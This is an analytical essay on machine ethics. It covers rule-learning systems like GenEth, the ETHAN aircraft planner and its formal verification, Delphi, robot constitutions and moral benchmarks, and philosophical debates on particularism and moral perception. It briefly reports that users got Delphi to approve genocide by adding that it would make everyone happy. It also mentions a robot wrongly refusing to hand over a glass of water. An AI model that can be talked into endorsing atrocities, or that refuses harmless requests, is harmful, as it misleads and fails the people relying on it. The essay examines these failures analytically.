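Ethicists supply the cases, features, scores and verdicts, and the software learns only the principle. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules to fit a set of examples. The software starts with a principle that counts every action as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum differences in score that the principle requires, until the principle no longer gives any verdict the ethicists rejected. If this would also lose a verdict they accepted, the software adds a clause to cover it.

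GenEth can also reveal that a category is missing. If an ethicist enters two cases with the same scores but opposite verdicts, the software detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases or score the existing features on a finer scale. In the driving example, the third case introduced features for speed and harm, and the fourth required a wider range of scores for collisions and harm. This partly answers Lundgren's thought experiment about a machine that can't detect factor C, because ethicists may discover at design time that C matters. But they must think of a case that depends on C, and the machine still needs a way to detect it.

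The learned principle also has gaps. For example, a driver could swerve out of the lane to avoid a child who runs into the road, while the automatic control would steer the car back. Taking control would score 2 better at staying in lane, so it is preferable under the first clause. Leaving the driver in control would score 2 better at preventing harm, so it is preferable under the third. Each action is therefore preferable to the other. None of the six cases set staying in lane against preventing harm, so they gave the software no basis for ranking the two. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything a driving system might do and expect further cases to refine the principle.

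Five ethicists tested GenEth's principles by answering 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the software's. On each question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the software.

That result makes the software look somewhat better than it is. About 60% of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the software every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. More importantly, the ethicists read descriptions of the cases, while the software worked from scores that people had already assigned. The test therefore measured how well the principle weighs duties, not whether a car could work out the scores from its sensors.

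MedEthEx, an earlier program by the same researchers, had an even smaller domain, the single dilemma of whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. The available scores allowed only 18 possible cases. The program learned from four of them and matched the ethicists' consensus on the other 14. Its rule was to challenge a decision that wasn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

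### The eldercare robot

A robot has to calculate its own scores while it operates. The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz applied GenEth's approach to a small humanoid robot for older people. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes their versions in simulation and on a physical robot.

The slides of Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list the ten perceptions that a patient-care robot can take into account. Two are that its battery is low or full. Three concern medication: a reminder is due, the robot has given one, or the patient has refused the dose. The other five are that the patient has not moved for a long time, is engaged, has had no interaction, has received a warning or has ignored one. The robot has six possible actions: charge, remind the patient, engage with the patient, warn, notify an overseer or look for a task.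 It scores each action on seven duties based on its perceptions, then sorts the actions by a learned principle to find the best one.

In one example, reminding the patient scores +1 for honouring commitments, −1 for staying ready and −1 for doing the patient good. Engaging with the patient has the same scores except for −1 on commitments, so reminding is clearly better. Charging is harder to compare with reminding because it scores 2 points higher on readiness and 2 points lower on commitments, but the principle ranks reminding higher. Notifying the overseer scores −2 for respect for autonomy because it means reporting the patient to someone else.

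People may supply some of the information behind the scores. In EthEl, an earlier medication reminder by the Andersons, an overseer such as a doctor entered the time of each dose, the greatest harm that could result from missing it and the number of hours before that harm would occur. From these entries, the software raised the scores for reminding and then notifying as time passed, so it didn't need to detect that a patient was in danger.

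This approach works well for pills, which come with a schedule, but it would work less well for the man lying on the living room floor. The closest of the ten perceptions is "persistent immobility", which could apply whether he is asleep or has collapsed. The robot has no perception for a man doing exercises on the floor. More cases from ethicists could improve how it weighs autonomy against harm, but it would still need new perceptions to tell these three situations apart.

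### What a proof about ETHAN establishes

The eldercare robot has a fixed list of actions, but an aircraft in an emergency may need a plan that nobody wrote in advance. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues address this problem with ETHAN, a system that controls an unmanned aircraft. They assume that its normal plans are ethical. If ETHAN has no suitable plan, or its plan isn't working, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which returns each plan labelled with the ethical concerns it may violate.

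The researchers consulted a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot to devise three scenarios. In the first, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has wandered onto the ground to the right. ETHAN ranks the concerns from 1, the least serious, to 4. The planner offers three routes:

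| Route | Concerns it may violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| Go straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

ETHAN first compares the most serious concern on each route. If two routes tie, it compares how many concerns they have at that rank, and then moves down to less serious ones. Here it turns left, because the most serious concern on that route has rank 2.

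The ranking ignores how likely or how severe a violation would be. A tiny risk of hitting a person counts as worse than certain damage to every light on the runway, because ETHAN checks only whether a plan carries the label. The ranking can change with context. The designers wrote a separate list of concerns for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air.

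The researchers verified ETHAN by replacing the planner with a component that generated randomly labelled plans, then using model checking to cover every combination of labels. With four concerns, a plan can carry any of 16 sets of labels, so three plans have 4,096 possible combinations. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the check showed that the system selected a plan only if all the others were labelled with some more serious violation.

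This proof is much stronger evidence than a few successful simulations because it covers every combination of labels, but it does not show that the labels are true. Suppose the planner fails to notice the member of staff to the right of the runway. It labels the right turn with damage to the aircraft alone, and the left turn with damage to the aircraft and the lights. ETHAN then turns right, as the researchers proved it would given those labels, and may kill the person.

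Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) state this limit in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, where they claim that the system provably chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". In the earlier paper, they wrote a stand-in for each scenario instead of building a general planner to supply the labels, so the labels on the three routes came from programmers who already knew where everyone was standing.

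A proof can also be based on an inaccurate model of the environment. Dennis and Slavkovik report that when researchers model-checked a version of Alan Winfield's rescue robot, the predicted chances of success differed greatly from those in experiments, largely because the modelled environment differed from the real one.

Designers must also decide what to prove. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and they doubt that asking stakeholders for their values is enough to guarantee that a system is correct. Even if ETHAN's ranking were checked perfectly, people could still object that it puts damage to animals or property in the wrong place.

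### Finding what matters in a scene

ETHAN needs a way to recognize a scene on the runway as a "collision with people". Greenberg proposed a process for this called moral-scene assessment. The machine would first look for minds in the scene that could suffer, and then for objects that might endanger or help them. It would then choose a suitable way to interact with each of them before reasoning about the injuries or insults its actions might cause.

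The proposal describes what a perception system should find but not how to find it. An object such as a knife may matter only because of who is near it, so an engineer could hardly write a rule for every combination. The obvious alternative is learning from examples. As early as 2006, Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks on cases of killing and letting die.

In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, written with Nallur and Dennis, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu argue that it is mathematically impossible to automate machine ethics with machine learning alone. They hold that ethical principles have to be statements, such as "premeditated murder is morally wrong", and that we need a stated definition of fairness to call a trained system unfair. They add that a machine applying a principle has to consider the facts of the present case,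 which aren't in any data about the past.

The point about fairness is good because without some standard nobody could say when the system had made a mistake. The point about new facts is weaker. Although a trained model learned from earlier cases, it receives the present case as its input and may classify it correctly without containing any explicit principle. Unlike GenEth, however, it can't output the principle that justified its answer unless someone adds a way to do so.

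Vivek Nallur, the paper's lead author, would rather have a machine switch between methods of reasoning and consult the preferences of the people affected. He discusses a telepresence robot that lets a relative see and talk to an elderly woman by video. If she is in the bedroom, the relative's wish to check on her conflicts with her privacy. Caregivers and medical experts told the researchers that measurable details of the case decide which value should take priority. The robot would need to detect those details, so this approach also depends on good classification.

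### Learning moral judgements from the public

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021, uses a language model instead of a list of duties. A user types a short description of an act, and the model returns a judgement such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The researchers trained it on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements by crowd workers. Many of the situations they judged came from online forums and an advice column.

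Delphi, a language model trained to make moral judgments, classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong, although nobody had written a rule about bears for it. It also classified exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child as wrong, so it had not just learned that saving a child justifies any action. In the original evaluation, human judges approved up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model with no special training for the task.

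Members of the public soon found weaknesses in Delphi. It condemned genocide, but approved if the user added that genocide would make everybody happy. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang et al., 2025), the journal version of the work, describes Delphi more modestly as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. It reports that Delphi generalised better than off-the-shelf models but had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

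Current language models are far more capable than Delphi, but it remains a clear example of how learning changes which choices designers make. Delphi's designers chose whose judgements to collect and which situations to ask about, rather than deciding for themselves that pleasing a child was a bad reason to kill a bear. Like the models that researchers test on vignettes, Delphi received its situations in words, after someone else had recognised what was happening.

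### Robot constitutions and tests with images

Models that accept both images and text can classify what a robot perceives. In *AutoRT* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers used such models to describe a robot's surroundings and suggest tasks for it. A "robot constitution", a set of written rules partly inspired by Asimov's laws, instructed the system to avoid tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. Although the designers fixed these rules in advance, the model classified objects as sharp or not at run time.

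In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) had models write rules for robots. They used AI to generate undesirable situations from real scenes and hospital injury reports, then had a model draft rules from these examples and amend them to add exceptions and detail. To test the results, they built the ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model has to judge whether behaviour is desirable in a range of situations, some in text and some with images.

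With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or one written by people. The remaining errors could include a robot refusing to hand someone a glass of water or agreeing to mix two dangerous cleaning products, and a single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between them.

Hospital reports are a sensible source of categories because they record injuries that designers might never have imagined. But they are biased toward physical injuries serious enough to bring someone to hospital, so a constitution drawn from them will probably cover burns more fully than broken promises or a patient's privacy.

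*MORALISE* (2025) covers more of morality, with 2,481 pairs of real images and text sorted by hand into 13 moral topics. Each pair is labeled with its topic and with whether the violation is in the image or the text. The second label is useful because a model could do well on violations in text without being able to recognize one in an image. A model must judge whether something is morally wrong and identify the norm at stake. The paper reports that the benchmark was a significant challenge for all 19 models tested. Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and today's may do much better.

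The benchmark's still images also don't test whether the home robot can tell when a situation raises a moral question. Someone had already judged that each image raised one, whereas most of what the robot's camera records is routine, such as an old man reading the newspaper. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Google DeepMind's successor to ASIMOV, comes closer to the robot's task. It includes generated videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, and it tests whether models can recognise the risk and when they would step in.

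## Whether a fixed scheme can capture moral categories

LADYBIRD, the ethical governor and the eldercare robot all worked from categories that people had drawn up in advance, and it is easy to think of situations those categories don't cover. Designers could add more categories, but it isn't obvious that any list could be long enough. Moral philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, usually by asking whether a good person follows principles or simply sees what matters in each case.

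### One act, many descriptions

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man moving his arm up and down. He is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa and killing a group of war criminals. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, points out that all these descriptions are correct but differ in ethical significance. Anscombe thought this was fatal to theories that judge acts by rules, including Immanuel Kant's.

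Kant's test applies to a person's maxim, the principle on which he acts. Roughly, he must not act on a maxim if its purpose would be defeated once everyone adopted it. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't get his loan. But the man at the pump has several maxims to choose from. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, notes that the maxim of moving one's arm passes the test, but the maxim of fatally poisoning the people in the house fails.

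*Kantian Maxims and Lying* (Pruss, 2000) discusses a case in which the two descriptions are much closer. A murderer comes to your door and asks where your friend is, without saying why. You have found out what he intends, so you lie. The maxim "lie to murderers" fails the test because, if everyone followed it, the murderer, who knows what he is, would expect a lie, and yours would not work. The maxim "lie to people you believe are murderers" passes, because he thinks you don't suspect him and so expects the truth. Pruss argues that your real maxim is "lie to murderers", since you care whether he is one, not what you believe. That may be right, but it seems odd that whether you may lie to save a friend should depend on such a fine distinction.

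A person could also cheat by making his maxim very specific. Pruss imagines someone who wants to kill a noisy neighbour and proposes to murder all men who trained as accountants, play the piano loudly at night in third-storey south-facing flats and are 181.223904 centimetres tall. Everyone could adopt this maxim with almost no effect, since it may apply to only one man. Pruss replies that no sane person could really act on it, because the neighbour's height has nothing to do with the reasons for killing him. This reply works for people because they already know height is irrelevant, but a trained classifier could learn to use height if it happened to correlate with the verdicts in the training examples.

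O'Neill's *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2013) argues that each act falls under many principles and each principle covers many acts. Testing principles therefore settles what to do only if all the principles that cover your act pass, or all of them fail, which is unusual.

O'Neill's solution in 1975 was to test the maxim on which the person actually acts. In *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, Timmons explains that because people can be ignorant or biased about what they are doing, the test can show only that someone decided well given how she saw her situation, not that her act was right. A home robot that had classified a collapsed man as asleep could pass the test with the maxim "let sleeping people sleep".

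Timmons prefers to use another of Kant's principles, that we should always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, to decide which facts belong in a maxim. Under this principle, a maxim should include facts about how an act affects people's humanity and leave out irrelevant ones such as an accountant's height. This is a reasonable answer to Anscombe, but designers would still have to work out which of the things a robot can detect bear on someone's humanity.

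Timmons also notes that simple act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the happiness it produces, avoids the problem because an act has the same consequences however anyone describes it. A utilitarian machine would still have to recognise happiness and suffering when it predicted those consequences.

### Knowing what to notice

The philosopher Barbara Herman accepts that people need some moral understanding of a situation before Kant's test can help them. In Herman's view, they get it from "rules of moral salience", which they usually absorb in childhood. These rules make people notice things like lying, stealing and other people's needs, and show them which acts require a justification, but they don't create duties. For example, a woman planning a surprise party for her husband notices that she will have to lie to him about Friday night. She considers the lie, though she may decide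 that it is harmless.

O'Neill calls this a "moral early warning system" and doubts that it solves the problem, because nothing shows that the rules people absorb pick out the right features. A child in a slave-owning family might have learned to notice rudeness to guests but not the treatment of the slaves. O'Neill also wonders how much would be left to decide by Kant's principle once these rules had been applied.

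Herman has since acknowledged that people grow up with some values that come from unjust institutions. In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) compares moral competence to reading. Someone who can date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Moral literacy is likewise a learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge, so a person who has it can go beyond what her parents taught her. The eldercare robot's ten perceptions serve the same function as Herman's rules, since they alert it to a refused dose before it uses its principle to rank actions, but the robot has no way to add an eleventh perception.

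Lawrence Blum, in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), distinguishes moral perception, which is seeing the moral features of a situation, from moral judgement, which is working out what a rule requires in a particular case. Suppose an old man spills soup on himself while his grown-up children are visiting. His daughter notices that he is ashamed, while his son sees only a mess. Both believe in treating people with dignity, but the son doesn't realise that the principle applies, so he won't reason about it, however good he is at moral reasoning. The daughter does realise it, and she then needs judgement to decide whether dignity calls for helping her father change his shirt or for pretending not to notice. For Blum, seeing or missing such features is one of the most important moral differences between people.

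O'Neill insists that after noticing something, we still have to decide what to do about it. A teacher who notices bullying, for example, must still decide whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner replies that the description often guides the response, since "teasing" suggests laughing it off and "bullying" suggests stepping in. Both points seem correct, so whoever chooses a machine's fixed labels also narrows down its actions. A playground robot with a label for teasing but none for bullying would probably step in too rarely, even if its designers had written good rules for protecting children.

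### The case against a complete list

Particularists doubt that morality depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a cautious version of the view, in which some moral principles may exist but moral thought doesn't depend on them. They are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person could do without. Generalists hold that moral thought does depend on principles. The encyclopedia's newer entry, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, traces particularism to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part".

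Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, points out that moral verdicts change as we learn more. Causing someone pain is wrong. It is not wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment for a crime, but it is wrong again if the court convicted the wrong person.

This example doesn't show that principles fail. A generalist can say that pain counts against an act every time and that just punishment sometimes outweighs it. Dancy makes the stronger claim that a feature can count against an act in one case and in favour of it in another. Enjoyment is a good example. If guests enjoy a practical joke, that is a reason to carry on with it, but if a bully enjoys his victim's tears, his enjoyment makes the bullying worse. The argument against fixed schemes then goes like this:

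1. Whether a feature counts for or against an act can depend on the other features of the situation.
2. There is no limit to the features that could make such a difference.
3. A fixed scheme has a finite list of features and gives each of them a constant effect.
4. So any fixed scheme will get some cases wrong.

If a classifier scores acts by adding up weights, and *w* is the weight for "someone enjoys it", then enjoyment changes the scores of the joke and the bullying by the same amount. No single value of *w* gets both cases right. If *w* is positive, the bully's pleasure improves his score, and if *w* is negative, the guests' laughter counts against the joke.

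Designers could add a separate weight for enjoying another person's suffering, and a neural network can learn such combinations of features without anyone listing them. So the third premise is true of simple scoring schemes but not of every classifier. GenEth is closer to a simple scheme because it pairs each feature with a duty to increase or reduce it. An ethicist could give the bully's pleasure a score of zero, but she would have to recognize the exception herself.

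The second premise is harder to avoid. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives the example of yellow shoelaces, which have no moral importance until you promise your girlfriend that you will wear them on a date. A generalist would say that only the promise matters and that a rule about promises covers the shoelaces. Tsu replies that someone could sincerely accept the rule and still, after a long day, fail to notice his laces. That shows only that having a rule does not guarantee noticing when it applies. But the generalist's answer works for a machine only if it can tell what colour shoelaces are. Even if its list of principles is short, it might have to recognise almost anything to follow them.

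Generalists can also write exceptions into their principles. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, "killing is wrong" becomes "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think we can state such exceptions in full. They argue that wise people reliably notice what matters and have finite minds, so the number of things that matter must be manageable.

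Tsu tries this with promises. Having promised to do something counts in favour of doing it, unless someone forced you to promise. But you should keep even a forced promise not to hurt innocent people. A promise to kill a friend's enemy or strangle a neighbour's cat doesn't count in favour of doing so. We could exclude all promises to do something immoral, but we would still need to exclude promises from which the other person has released you.

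The exclusion is even less use to a machine, because the machine could apply it only if it already knew which acts are immoral. Pekka Väyrynen makes a related point in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*. If "murder" means wrongful killing, then "murder is always wrong" has no exceptions but is trivial. A robot with that rule would still have to work out which killings were wrongful.

### Do moral categories have a shape?

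John McDowell denies that we could write down what a good person knows as a set of rules. Such a person has a capacity to read the details of situations. McDowell's argument depends on what philosophers call shapelessness:

1. The acts to which a moral word applies may have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-moral terms.
2. A rule for applying the word in non-moral terms would have to state what they have in common.
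3. So there may be no such rule, and people who apply the word correctly must be doing something other than following one.

Cruel acts include kicking a dog, imitating a classmate's stammer, leaving one child out of a party and giving a recovering alcoholic a bottle of whisky. They involve different movements, objects and injuries, and some involve no movement at all. It is hard to say what they share except that they are cruel. McDowell thinks people can recognise cruelty because they share a form of life, just as they can tell whether an utterance is an assertion, an appeal or an explanation.

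Tsu supports McDowell with cases in which features that usually count against an act seem not to, such as the pain of a blood test or a lie in a game of bluffing. The blood test is not very convincing. The pain would make it wrong for a nurse to use a needlessly thick needle, so it must matter a little even when the nurse is careful. The lie is better evidence, since it is hard to see why a lie the rules allow should count against a player at all.

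If McDowell is right, designers can't define cruelty in terms of sensor measurements such as brightness and temperature, however they combine them. A decision tree like LADYBIRD's could therefore never capture it. This leaves open whether a machine could learn to recognise cruelty without a definition.

### The pattern reply

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argued against shapelessness. They accept that verdicts change as we learn more. Breaking a promise seems wrong until we hear that it saved a life, and seems wrong again when we hear that many more people died as a result. But they think there must be a pattern in how such facts lead to verdicts:

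1. People learn moral words from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply those words to an unlimited number of new cases.
3. They could not do this unless the cases had something in common for them to grasp.
4. So there is a pattern in the non-moral facts.

They also claim that shapelessness conflicts with a platitude Tsu discusses in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), that words apply to things because of how those things are. Two acts that are alike in every non-moral respect therefore can't differ morally. This is true but doesn't establish much, because identical situations would get the same verdict even if we described every possible situation completely and tossed a coin once for each description. Nobody could learn such a scheme from examples, so the argument from learning is stronger.

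One reply comes from connectionism, the view that the mind works like a network of simple units. The philosopher Paul Churchland holds that people learn prototypes, or typical examples, and judge new cases by their similarity to these, so no single feature has to be present in every case. A child who has learned about cruelty from teasing and kicking can recognise a cruel nickname because it is similar enough to those examples.

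Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that "has enough of the central features" is itself a pattern. Tsu objects that this can't explain why one act is a more typical case of cruelty than another. But a scheme that measured similarity would explain it while still using only non-moral facts. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a pattern. Moral categories may well lack a feature that every case shares, but they probably have some regularity that a finite mind can learn.

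Such a regularity might be learnable even if it can't be stated as a short rule. Suppose an act is cruel if it has at least 11 of 20 features. Listing every sufficient combination of 11 features would take 167,960 entries, but a rule that counts features takes only one sentence. Now suppose that some features matter more than others, and that their importance depends on which other features are present. The rule may then need a weight for each of the 20 features, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, or 1,350 weights in all. A small network can store these weights and adjust them as it learns from examples, but there are too many for a parent to teach a child as a rule or for a judge to read out in court.

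Shapelessness doesn't prevent a trained model from learning moral categories. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that factors not specific to morality can explain shapelessness. If so, "cruel" may be no harder to learn in principle than an ordinary word like "messy", which people also apply without a definition.

But the pattern reply doesn't show that a model will learn the right pattern. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns. If somebody is crying in nearly every cruel scene in the training data, a model may learn to detect crying. It would then classify a funeral as cruel and miss the cruelty when a child is left out of a party but doesn't cry. Delphi approved of genocide if it would make everybody happy, which suggests an error of this kind. If nobody can state the right pattern, designers can't check a model's rule against it. They have to test the model on cases,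 including ones that look unlike the training data.

### Killing and letting die

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini tested this idea by training small networks on cases in which one person kills another or allows the other to die. Every case involved two people, Jack and Jill, and Guarini could combine the two acts with six motives and eight consequences. The network received a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", then "kills", then "Jack", followed by a motive or a consequence. Each phrase was a pattern of numbers across eight input units. A layer of 24 hidden units built a representation of the case, and another 24 units stored a copy until the next phrase arrived. The single output unit was supposed to give 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

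Guarini trained networks in two ways. In one, the network learned a verdict only for the complete case. In the other, it also learned verdicts for the parts as they arrived. The second way was always faster, and some networks could learn only that way.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Some cases came from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argues that if either disconnecting yourself or abortion after rape is permissible, so is the other. A common objection is that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills.

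Guarini took no side. The network trained on four cases of killing to free oneself from a burden imposed by others and four cases of letting someone die for the same reason. It learned to classify the killings as impermissible and the cases of letting die as permissible, and it did so for all 33 new cases of each kind in the test.

Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases. The values of its hidden units place each case in a 24-dimensional space, where similar cases lie close together, although nobody had specified which cases were similar. Revenge and the suffering of innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and relief from extreme suffering moved it the other way.

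The network classified one case of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible. Surprisingly, this case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones on a measure of distance that allows for how spread out each group is. Guarini suggests that killing counts against the act and freedom from the burden counts in its favour at both stages of processing, but that freedom has more weight than killing in the hidden units and less at the output. When Guarini replaced "kills" with a meaningless input, the classification changed to permissible, which fits this explanation.

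Guarini concluded that the network uses contributory standards, on which a feature always pushes a verdict in the same direction but not always with the same force. Planning may not fit this pattern, since it may make the killings in a bank robbery worse but make the killings by an army defending its country less bad by keeping them under control. A principle could also be true but too long for anyone to use. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini uses the idea of a surveyable standard, which is short and simple enough for a person to reason with.

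These experiments count against the most extreme particularism, on which features contribute only as an indivisible whole, but they don't refute Dancy's more moderate view. They also provide little evidence about shapelessness, because Guarini's inputs were phrases such as "kills" and "freedom from imposed burden". The network never had to distinguish killing from letting die, which might be harder for a hospital robot than anything Guarini's network did. The result about distance could also change under another measure, as Guarini accepts.

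### Changing one's mind about a case

A person who noticed that killing to escape a burden resembled the permissible cases might decide that she had misclassified it. Thomson hoped that readers would react to the violinist in this way. The network could not, because, as Guarini points out, it only classifies, although a separate process could examine its internal representations, identify the standards they seem to follow and compare those with its verdicts. The results could then change how the network classifies later cases. Guarini did not build this process. In today's systems, people do much of this work when they examine a model's mistakes and retrain it.

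Kant's distinction between determining and reflecting judgement helps explain what the network lacks. In O'Neill's example, I make a determining judgement when I already have the category "chaffinch" and ask whether a bird fits it. I make a reflecting judgement when I have only the bird and try to work out what kind it is. A classifier with fixed labels can do only the first. Kant had theoretical judgements in mind, and O'Neill doubts that we can use reflecting judgement to decide what to do, because an act we are still considering doesn't exist yet and so can't be examined. Vaccarino Bremner nevertheless gives it a role in ethics, saying we can use it to revise our principles when a case doesn't fit them.

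A fixed scheme that matched everyone's present judgements might not last. Badea and Artus describe the flying wedge, an early American football tactic in which the whole team linked arms and charged in front of the ball carrier. It broke no rule, but it was dangerous and made the game dull, so the sport banned it. People may not have realised how much they valued skill and flair until the wedge threatened them. New situations can similarly change moral categories. Nobody needed a view on whether a company may imitate a dead man's voice to comfort his widow until software could do it. A model trained on earlier judgements might give an answer, but people would have no settled judgement for it to match.

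### Schemes for one job

Fixed schemes can still be useful. The arguments against them depend on unusual circumstances, such as a promise about shoelaces or a bully's enjoyment, and designers can keep many of these away from a machine by giving it a narrow job. MedEthEx had such a narrow job that ethicists could check every possible case, and it didn't need a general theory of autonomy.

How often a machine classifies things also matters. Suppose a fixed scheme misclassifies one case in a thousand. A medication reminder that deals with two doses a day will make a mistake about once every 500 days, and a nurse can probably correct it. A general home robot that classifies 200 situations a day will make a mistake about every five days, and some of those could involve a man on the floor. The robot would need a much lower error rate to make mistakes as rarely as the reminder, even though it has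 to deal with far stranger situations.

Another advantage of written rules is that people can argue about them before anyone switches the machine on. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks rules are essential for solving moral problems together. In one of Clark's examples, Muslim parents want their daughter to miss school activities that involve physical closeness to boys, while the head teacher would rather let the girl decide. Clark thinks both sides have to start by stating their principles. Tsu replies that they could explain themselves through stories or the details of their own lives, but agrees that summary rules help in emergencies, when nobody has time to deliberate.

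According to *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy also allows that a principle can serve as a reminder of the importance a feature can have. A designer could treat a list of morally relevant features in the same way. The list might be the whole scheme for a pill dispenser, but a home robot would use it as a checklist and would also need some way to respond when what matters isn't on it.

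## Judging outcomes with incomplete knowledge

A robot could have a complete list of the things that matter morally and still fail to identify which of them are present in the living room. Suppose it finds a man lying on the floor and doesn't intervene, and he turns out to have had a stroke. Whether it acted wrongly depends on whether we judge it by what was true, what its evidence supported, or what it took to be true.

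### Three senses of "wrong"

The philosopher Derek Parfit separated these standards in *On What Matters*. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* gives the definitions, which all build on the ordinary sense of "wrong":

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true.
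- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would ordinarily count as wrong, supposing that we held the beliefs for which the available evidence provides decisive reasons and that these were true.

In one of the magazine's examples, someone takes a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for fun. Unknown to him, the candy contains a deadly poison, so he saves the baby's life. His act is wrong given his beliefs (the belief-relative sense) but not given the facts (the fact-relative sense). In another case, a kinder person sees that the candy is marked as poisonous to infants, fails to draw the obvious conclusion and lets the baby eat it. She acts wrongly given the facts and her evidence, but not given her beliefs.

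The same distinctions apply to the home robot if we count the descriptions and probabilities it computes as its beliefs:

| What happens | Given the facts | Given the evidence | Given the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man collapses in the position he usually sleeps in. The robot classifies him as asleep and leaves him. | wrong | right | right |
| The camera records a heavy fall, but the robot classifies him as asleep and leaves him. | wrong | wrong | right |
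| He pretends to collapse, convincingly, to amuse his grandson. The robot calls an ambulance. | wrong | right | right |
| He pretends to collapse, but the robot classifies him as asleep and leaves him. | right | wrong | right |

Judging acts by the robot's beliefs is a poor standard for a machine, because all four acts are right by that standard. A robot that classified everybody as asleep would meet it every time. The standard can still help engineers find faults, because an act that is wrong even given the robot's beliefs points to a problem in how the robot chooses rather than in how it classifies.

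When we apply Parfit's evidence-relative sense to probabilistic evidence, it is better to say that the evidence supports a belief about the chances, and that the robot should act on that belief. Suppose the man is 95% likely to be asleep. If we said that the robot has decisive reason to believe he is asleep, and should therefore leave him, the 5% chance that he is dying would play no part in the decision.

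The Philosophers' Magazine considers whether we could use a single sense of "wrong" and add what we are taking as given, as in "wrong, given only what she knew". It concludes that we can't make sense of "given only", because if you know only that a child is drowning in front of you, what you ought to do still depends on whether two more are drowning behind you. This is a difficulty if "given only" means imagining a world that contains nothing else. But a rescue robot doesn't need to imagine such a world. It can estimate the probability that other children are in the water, and under the evidence-relative standard it should act on that probability along with the rest of its evidence.

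### The drug that is certainly not the best

Frank Jackson devised the best-known case for judging acts by the agent's evidence, which Mason (2013) quotes in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

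Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10 points, relief 8 and death −10,000. Drug A then has an expected value of nearly 8, while B and C each have one of (10 − 10,000) ÷ 2, or −4,995.

The case also rules out instructing a machine to choose the act most likely to be the best. Drug A has no chance of being the best, while B and C each have a 50% chance. A medical robot following this instruction would therefore choose B or C, with a 50% chance of curing the patient and a 50% chance of killing them.

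Philosophers who judge acts by their actual results are called objectivists, and some of them keep to that view even in a case like this. Fred Feldman, for example, accepts that the right act is to give the drug that would in fact be best. Jackson replies that a moral theory has to guide people, so it needs "a story from the inside" about what an agent can think and act on. Mason agrees with Jackson's verdict but finds this reason for it weak, because telling someone to do what a reasonable person would do in her position is not much help if she isn't reasonable.

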